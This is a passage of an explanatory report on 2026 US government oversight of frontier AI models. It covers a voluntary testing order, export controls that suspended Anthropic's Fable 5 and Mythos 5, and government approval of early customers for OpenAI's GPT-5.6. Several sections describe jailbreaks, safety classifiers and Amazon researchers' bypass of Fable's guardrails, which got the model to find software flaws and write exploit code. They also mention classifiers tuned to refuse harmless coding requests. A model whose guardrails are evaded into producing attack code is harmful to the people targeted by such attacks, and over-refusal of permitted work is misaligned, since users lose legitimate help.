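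At least two such powers were plausible candidates, the Defense Production Act and export control. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February, and Biden had based the reporting duty in his 2023 order on it, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explains. Ten days after signing the June order, the administration used export-control law to require a licence for foreign users of two Anthropic models. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal grounds for this requirement novel and uncertain.

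The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of section 3(c). The actions did contradict the impression the fact sheet gave, but they did not breach the text, because Commerce was not claiming authority from section 3. The legal dispute was over how far the export statute reaches, which the June order does not affect.

The government also gave up less in section 3(c) than it appeared to. Trump invoked no statute as authority for the framework, and Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without one. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights against the government, so a company could not sue to enforce the clause. A developer that objected to a licence requirement would have to show that the agency lacked the power to impose it under the law it was using. The clause had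 some political weight as a statement of the president's intentions. Sacks wrote that he did not believe Trump would allow a licensing system, but added that "bureaucratic mission creep is always a danger".

### Defending government and private networks

Most of the rest of the order deals with computer security. Within 30 days, agencies had to prioritize defending military, intelligence and civilian government systems. CISA had to make it easier for local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order also called for the federal government to hire more security specialists and look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it creates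 no new crime.

The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. This could be useful because when models find thousands of flaws at once, somebody has to check which ones are real and decide which to fix first. But the choice of the Treasury puzzled people in the industry, because CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology usually do such work. CSIS attributed the choice to Bessent's involvement in the issue and to concern for the banks. It also noted that most of the government's expertise is in agencies that the Treasury only has to consult. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, added that the order does not specify how agencies will find the staff to test advanced models.

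### Reactions

Some critics thought the order was too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Just Security praised the benchmark but argued that a voluntary system misses the developers that most need watching, such as a reckless company or one that stops cooperating later. CSIS doubted that much would change, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISI. The White House defended the order's limited scope, saying that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

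Others, both supporters and opponents of regulation, expected it to lead to something much stronger. Bannon predicted an approval system like the one for atomic energy and promised to campaign for it. Caleb Max, who heads an AI industry trade group, told Politico that government measures of this kind "typically only get tighter, not looser". NetChoice, another trade group, trusted Trump, but not his successors, to keep the framework voluntary.

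This could happen without any new law. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that a voluntary scheme with wide participation tends to become a standard of care, the level of caution expected of any responsible company. A developer that stayed out would then look careless to its customers and investors. In the weeks after the signing, though, companies felt pressure mainly because they had seen what happened to Anthropic's Fable. They felt they had to keep the government happy even though, as Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported on 10 July, Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act and the administration still called the order's provisions voluntary.

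The order also had a good deal of support as a compromise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called it an important step. Frazier and Rozenshtein had made the best case for it in May, when they defended the almost identical draft. They accepted that reviews could slow companies down and that officials could use the choice of partners to pick winners. But they argued that without an agreed procedure, the government would still seek access to powerful models, privately and on terms that changed from case to case. Events the following month supported this argument, although they also showed that a written procedure did not stop officials from going around it.

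Some who accepted the general idea objected to the NSA's role. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, thought the plan was functionally identical to Biden's voluntary testing, but said a civilian agency should deal with domestic companies. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but worried that giving the NSA director so much discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. He had some reason to worry, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court.

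Just Security raised a different concern, that the arrangement might favor the largest developers. Under the order, agencies were to design the framework "with AI developers", and no other group is mentioned. Leading companies could therefore help write the rules on who gets the best models first, and smaller competitors would struggle to catch up. This danger is real in a model's first months, when early access is most valuable. Permanent restriction seems less likely, because developers make money by selling models widely and can leave the voluntary scheme.

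## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The public version, Fable 5, had been available for three days and did not return until 1 July. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to cut off an AI model that the public was already using.

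### Two versions of one model

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest guardrails Anthropic had ever put on a model. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

Much of the protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. When a classifier blocked a question about hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. It called this the safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin was much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. The wide margin annoyed programmers with innocent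 questions, but it also meant that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only material that Anthropic had blocked out of caution.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's guardrails. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a range of dangerous ones. Anthropic warned at the launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's guardrails without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

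Anthropic had told officials about the release several times beforehand, and they had not objected, according to Axios reporting quoted in Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*. The Commerce Department had also tested Fable without finding significant problems, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

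### Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that the company's researchers had got past Fable's guardrails and obtained information about cyberattacks. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and the company said only that governments often consult it about security risks. Other technology companies also spoke to the White House, but several people familiar with the matter told the New York Times that Jassy's message had the most influence.

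At 1:15 p.m. on Friday, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. They cited national security without saying what the problem was, according to people briefed on the discussions. In several calls that afternoon, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. The formal letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m.

Sacks, by then outside the White House, gave the fullest defence of the order on X the next day. He said he had spoken to many people inside and outside the administration, and that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused". He said officials then imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to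 lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. He added that a company which had always put safety first was now putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this, saying Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic was asking for details of the problem but also let the 90-minute deadline pass with Fable still online.

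In the letter, Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He gave no reason for the restriction, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The restriction applied until further notice, and Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

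The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic has no quick way to tell which of its users in the country are foreigners. It would also have had to check the foreign employees of its business customers and shut out many of its own staff. Because the order took effect at once, the company disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

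*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made the consequences of the order hard to ignore. But Anthropic faced criminal penalties for every foreigner it failed to screen out, which was reason enough on its own to shut down.

### The negotiations and the return

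Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder and chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei kept a low profile, which reduced friction between the two sides, according to people cited in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

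The administration initially wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted* (Caffier, 2026) cites WIRED reporting in which several experts doubted that any model could meet that standard. If officials had insisted on it, Fable could not have come back, and the same standard would have kept every competing model off the market too.

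Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and listed the partners in an annex. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that defend or operate critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the version with fewer guardrails came back first. This makes some sense because the government knew exactly who would be using Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

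On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other domestic and international partners. Reuters saw the letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for the government to ask;
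- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The mention of future models matters most because Anthropic now risked a new licence requirement if it stopped cooperating with reviews that were voluntary under the June order.

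Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government had supposedly issued the order because Fable's guardrails were weak. According to Anthropic, however, the government's own testers at CAISI examined the guardrails before and after this change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

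Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their guardrails, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires from an attacker, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic and the government had no such scale on 12 June, when the company was describing a minor finding and officials were describing a cyber weapon.

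### How the export rules work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to software and technical information as well as physical goods.

The law treats releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. For example, if a company in Texas shows controlled engine designs to a visiting Brazilian engineer, it has made a deemed export to Brazil.

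Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, complained that the administration was allowing exports of AI chips to China while denying leading American models to Canadian green card holders in the United States. His example was probably mistaken, because the letter used the term "foreign persons", which under the regulations does not include permanent residents, as the Harvard Law Review explains. But a Canadian on a temporary work visa would have needed a licence.

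BIS normally publishes its controls as rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The government has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letters take effect immediately and require neither public comment nor approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that no other agencies had carried out a review in Anthropic's case, S&P Global (2026) reported.

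Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

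The second provision is a weak basis for a worldwide ban. It might justify keeping Fable from a Chinese company with ties to military intelligence, but hardly from a hospital in Norway. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says public facts supported a fear of foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

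### Is using a hosted model an export?

People use Fable by sending text over the internet and getting text back. The model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which stay on the servers of Anthropic or its cloud providers. Because users never receive a copy, Commerce had to treat access to a model as an export of the model.

Commerce's case is strongest for the model weights, which are the actual technology. Giving them to a foreign employee of Anthropic is probably a deemed export. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could backfire, because some of those employees might be needed to fix the guardrails.

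Rozenshtein suggests that the government could justify restricting ordinary users' access by pointing to what the model writes. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled products, some of which are cyberattack tools. If Fable explained to a foreigner how to build one, the answer might be an export. A ban on all access would then be a precaution against such answers, and the government would have to show that the guardrails could not stop them.

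Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a developer asks a competitor's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access to a model may therefore gradually transfer its capabilities. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of distillation. The export lawyer Loveless adds a more general argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian technology with military uses that they exist to govern.

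The government's main difficulty is BIS's past positions. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency said that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions since, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In 2016, BIS added that a release must actually reveal technology, not just make access possible. Fable users do not see the model's weights or source code.

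Ordinary software poses a similar problem for the distillation argument. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code, the form that machines run. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but giving him object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review questions why laborious copying should count as a release for a model when it does not for a program.

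The theory about answers is more promising, but Lutnick didn't use it in his letter. He restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled product that their answers would help someone build.

Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, which suggests that its members did not think the agency already had that power. Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for software already widely available to the public.

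Rozenshtein called the government's authority "facially plausible" the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's wording makes the government's case look weaker. Commerce probably had the power to keep the weights from foreign employees, but probably not to require a licence for each foreigner who only typed questions into Fable, and those users were by far the larger group.

No court ruled on the order's legality before Fable came back. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act, and cited a law that bars presidents from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to undo. Kessler gave no sign of doubting the department's authority when he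 told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the procedure in the June order.

### Why did the administration act?

There were real grounds for concern. The flaws Anthropic disclosed in April had shown what a Mythos model could do, and only guardrails kept Fable 5 from doing the same. The warning also came from a major Anthropic investor that stood to lose money if it raised a false alarm.

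Amazon's researchers obtained much less alarming results. According to Anthropic's 30 June account, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested less capable models. Those that could find the same flaws included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

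Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and its 12 June statement had mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, not the demonstration code. But people outside the company reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the research and said "It's not a jailbreak". She thinks defenders need models to do exactly this kind of work. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's best model could do the same things. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the ban (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

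Whether the comparison with other models settles the question depends on the standard for restricting a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two. Under the narrower one, which Anthropic relies on in its defence, a government can restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something new. Under the broader one, a government can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the broader standard too easily, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. However, that standard would also have covered GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict.

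An administration official told Axios that this was because only Mythos had reached the level of concern, and that any later model that reached it would have to go through the government before release. This explanation is coherent, since officials may have accepted Fable's release because they trusted its guardrails, then lost that trust when Amazon got past them. They could not have known on Friday afternoon how much further the technique would go. That uncertainty justifies a short pause better than an 18-day worldwide ban, because Anthropic and outside experts could compare the results with other models fairly quickly.

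Brown also asks why, if Fable was so dangerous, Americans could keep using it while Britons and Canadians could not. Export law largely explains the difference, because it gives Commerce power over transfers to foreigners but not over an American's use of an American product. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether, and the order had the same result.

#### Suspected Chinese access

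On 13 June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would explain the urgency and the reference to military intelligence. But the report relies on one anonymous source, who did not identify the group or explain how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the controls. That would be strange if they wanted the company's help in stopping it, though they may have kept quiet to protect intelligence sources. The claim is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

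#### Retaliation

Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, and some of the administration's public comments were hostile. The day after the letter, Hegseth boasted that the Pentagon had thrown the company out of its building "forever" and wrote that "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." The New York Times, as cited by Caffier, reported that some Anthropic employees were convinced the administration was trying to harm their business. Dean Ball could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

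Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities. White House and intelligence officials had recently been pushing for a classified contract between Anthropic and the NSA, which is independent evidence for his second claim. Trump then told Axios, in an interview posted on 19 June, that he did not see the company as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" after the Commerce order, as Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports. He also said that Amodei had "responded to us very quickly."

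Retaliation is a weak explanation for the order as a whole. An administration set on punishing Anthropic would have had little reason to praise the company a week later and lift the controls soon afterwards. It also asked OpenAI that same month to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Trump's remark does not rule out a grudge among other officials, and it does not refute Sacks's criticism of what Amodei did before the letter, because Trump was praising what Anthropic did afterwards. The old quarrel may still have made officials less willing to believe Amodei when he told them the bypass was minor.

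#### Improvisation

The signs of haste are much clearer. Officials imposed a worldwide ban about a day after Jassy's warning. They didn't explain the problem when they demanded the shutdown, and they relied on a provision about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict users in every country. According to the New York Times, NSA officials, whom Trump had just put in charge of deciding which models were dangerous, were not involved in the decision, but Baran attributes some of the concern to NSA reviewers.

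Kessler denied that the government had simply reacted to Amazon. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the House committee, but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked who had done the evaluation, he referred them to CAISI. His account is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's earlier testing, which had raised no significant concerns, or with CAISI's later praise for the original guardrails. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

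The evidence best fits a sincere but exaggerated worry about hacking that officials acted on before checking it. The June order was meant to prevent this kind of scramble, but the agencies were still building its testing procedure. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous model. Amodei had called for such a power days earlier, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Anthropic had helped bring this on itself by inviting far-reaching controls, but still called the export-control order "truly outrageous".

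### Customers and allies

Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Those users lost it for about 19 days but could still use the company's older models. For most of them this was an inconvenience, but businesses that had already built products on Fable had more to lose. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion told the court each day without the model eroded its ability to survive.

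Subscribers also got less than Anthropic had first offered. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* reported at the launch that paid plans would include Fable at no extra cost for 14 days, until 22 June. Subscribers got about three days before the shutdown and another seven after Fable returned, when it could use no more than half of their weekly allowance. For two weeks, the order also took a defensive tool, Mythos 5, away from the security teams in Project Glasswing who were fixing software flaws.

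Investors do not seem to have worried much about the episode. On 1 June, Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, after a funding round that valued it at more than $900 billion. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the ban barely changed its central forecast of a listing in late 2026 at about $1.1 trillion, though the ban made very bad outcomes more likely until Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, four weeks earlier than forecast. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), was more worried about a "chilling effect" on research, because other developers might hesitate to release a model that the government could shut down within hours.

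The reaction abroad was sharper. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it went offline. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, said that sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons", but also blamed Britain's own regulators for putting safety ahead of building AI capacity.

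The Congressional Research Service wrote in October that the shutdown had reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on American technology. It is harder to tell how much those countries have actually changed, since politicians' statements are much easier to find than cancelled contracts or new budgets. Replacing an American frontier model is expensive and slow, and an outage of less than three weeks does not by itself justify the cost.

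The restrictions in Lutnick's letter applied to allies such as Britain and France exactly as they applied to China. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's guardrails before the launch, yet Anthropic now needed a licence to let the institute's British staff use the model. The exemption of 26 June did not cover them, because the US government had approved only American organisations.

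## OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the government-approved customer list

OpenAI was already showing officials its next model when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. It had also given the government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing, as Rozen (2026) reports in *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*. Talks about GPT-5.6 began roughly a month before its launch and included meetings between Altman and the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company knew it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to approve customers individually or to limit initial access to about 20 of them.

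### The request

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners while agencies worked on the testing framework from Trump's June order. Neither office has the power to forbid a release. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The government's earlier objection over Mythos Preview concerned a model that some organisations were already using.

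Altman and Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, a source told Axios. The same day, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would begin with a limited preview, which he said was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

He followed up on Thursday with a memo, which The Information first reported. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. He also told staff that OpenAI had made clear to officials that it did not want to release models this way in the long term.

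The preview began on Friday 26 June and covered three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-priced one; and Luna, which was cheap and fast. Customers could use them through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to a model, and through its coding tool Codex, but not yet through ChatGPT.

Some outsiders had been using GPT-5.6 well before this. Theo Browne, chief executive of the chatbot platform T3 Chat, later wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not say why he lost access, but the government's limit may have been the reason.

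### How the list worked

OpenAI sent the government a list of proposed customers and got feedback on it, executives said at a briefing described in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. They said they could not share details of how the White House reached its decisions. The government published no criteria for choosing customers, and companies it rejected had no way to appeal.

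OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was worded more mildly than Altman's memo. It refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI simply told officials who they were. But Altman had written of "approving access", and both Axios and AP (2026) reported on the day of the launch that the government had approved the customers, so it almost certainly did.

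Axios and AP also put the number of customers at about 20. OpenAI's announcement mentions only a "small group". OpenAI did not name the organisations or say what kind they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Anthropic said that the partners Lutnick cleared to use Mythos 5 that same Friday worked on critical infrastructure. No similar information was public about OpenAI's customers, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had favoured companies that would use GPT-5.6 to fix security flaws or had only removed names that worried them.

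OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some international partners, whereas Anthropic's exemption covered only American organisations. If officials agreed to OpenAI's plan, they were more lenient with GPT-5.6. A reasonable explanation is that Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails than Fable 5, while OpenAI was previewing models with the strongest safeguards it had yet built.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond called the arrangement "CFIUS-but-for-API-access" in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. CFIUS is the federal committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. It also works case by case and mostly in private, but under a statute that sets deadlines for its reviews, and no such statute existed for the GPT-5.6 list.

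### How much GPT-5.6 resembled Mythos

An anonymous source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. "This is what's happening with models of that caliber," the source said. Officials wanted to be sure that the companies had adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's documents partly support this. The company called Sol its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Sol appeared to be slightly behind the newer Mythos 5.

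Sol did less well against real web browsers. When OpenAI tested it on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack on its own. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had built a complete attack on the Linux kernel. The comparison is rough because the two companies tested different software under different conditions, but it suggests that Sol was closer to Mythos at finding flaws than at turning them into attacks.

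OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate its models' dangerous abilities. "High" is one level below "Critical", the top rating. OpenAI also acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release, so it had its own safety grounds for going slowly, regardless of its view of the customer list.

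The "Mythos-like" explanation is much more convincing for Sol than for the cheaper GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, and GPT-5.5 was already on the market. Terra may have been better at hacking than that comparison implies, since OpenAI reported strong cyber improvements in all three models. But if Terra was no more dangerous than GPT-5.5, keeping it from the public for two weeks achieved very little.

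The request fit an administration official's statement during the Anthropic dispute that any later model reaching Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the request that officials were starting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. However, the agencies had not finished the classified benchmark that was supposed to define the level. Until they did, officials used their own judgment to decide which models were "Mythos-like", and other developers could not tell in advance whether their models would qualify.

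### General release

CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed the Axios report, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official also said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that Trump's June order bars mandatory licensing. The licensing claim repeats the overstatement in the White House's fact sheet on the order.

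OpenAI's account was closer to the one in Axios. The company said it had received a green light from government leadership (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Altman told CNBC about a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials.

The White House's statement was legally correct, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait and officials had no formal permission to give. But it is misleading about what happened. OpenAI withheld its most important product from nearly all its customers until officials were satisfied, and in late June the government had the final say over who could use it. The White House's position also made the episode harder to challenge, because it left no formal decision for a court to review.

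Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' safety that came out with the general release, describes some strict safeguards:

- Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.
- Classifiers check some answers as the model writes them, and the safeguards can stop an unsafe answer before it reaches the user.
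- OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI had already announced the third measure when the preview began, and the report does not attribute any of the measures to the government. OpenAI also rated the models' hacking ability the same at the end of the preview as at the beginning. The two weeks were still of some use, because people inside and outside the government kept attacking the safeguards. Neither side has published enough to show how much safer this made the models.

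CAISI had few resources for the job. Axios reported that its operating budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's AI Action Plan. In June it could concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, but if several developers wanted reviews at once, a shortage of testers could delay their releases even when officials had no particular concern about the models.

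### Did OpenAI have a choice?

OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. It was formally voluntary because, as Cybersecurity Dive pointed out, the company was complying with a request, not a binding order. OpenAI did not respond when the publication asked why it had complied.

OpenAI said in its announcement that compliance was "the strongest path to broader availability", which partly explains its decision. The events of the previous two weeks help explain why it took this view. OpenAI could have declined without breaking the June order, but the Commerce Department could then have sent it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Fable 5 was still offline on the day OpenAI announced its preview.

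OpenAI might well have won a lawsuit over such a letter, because the legal case for controlling foreigners' access to a hosted model is weak. But a lawsuit would probably have taken much longer than the couple of weeks Altman expected to wait. OpenAI was also exploring a stock market listing, and a public fight with the government would have worried investors. Nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI with export controls, and what had just happened to Anthropic made such a threat unnecessary.

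Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* had described this kind of pressure when the White House intervened over access to Mythos. The White House had no specific authority to block a model's deployment, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored its request. The request had force because refusing risked damaging an already poor relationship. By late June developers had more to fear, because the government had shown that it could get a model taken off the market within hours.

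Still, OpenAI cooperated partly by choice. It had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic shutdown, and Altman had wanted to show them GPT-5.6 before anyone made him restrict it. He later called the process "very productive" and the government's technical capabilities "impressive", though he had good reason to be polite, since the same officials would probably look at his next model.

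The customer list looks like the least voluntary part of the arrangement. OpenAI had not anticipated it. On the day the list took effect, the company wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default" and complained that it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

The White House got early access to GPT-5.6 and a say over its first partners by asking OpenAI, whose executives said at their briefing that no voluntary framework existed yet. A finished framework might have limited the White House's role. Against Anthropic, Commerce used export law. Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* therefore overstates the role of the June order's "voluntary" system when it says the government used that system to shape the release of two powerful models.

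Altman seemed ready to accept government testing as a regular part of releasing a model if it was "understandable, fair and quick". The GPT-5.6 review was fairly quick, but people outside it could hardly understand it, and without published criteria nobody could check whether it was fair.

### The split among Trump's technology allies

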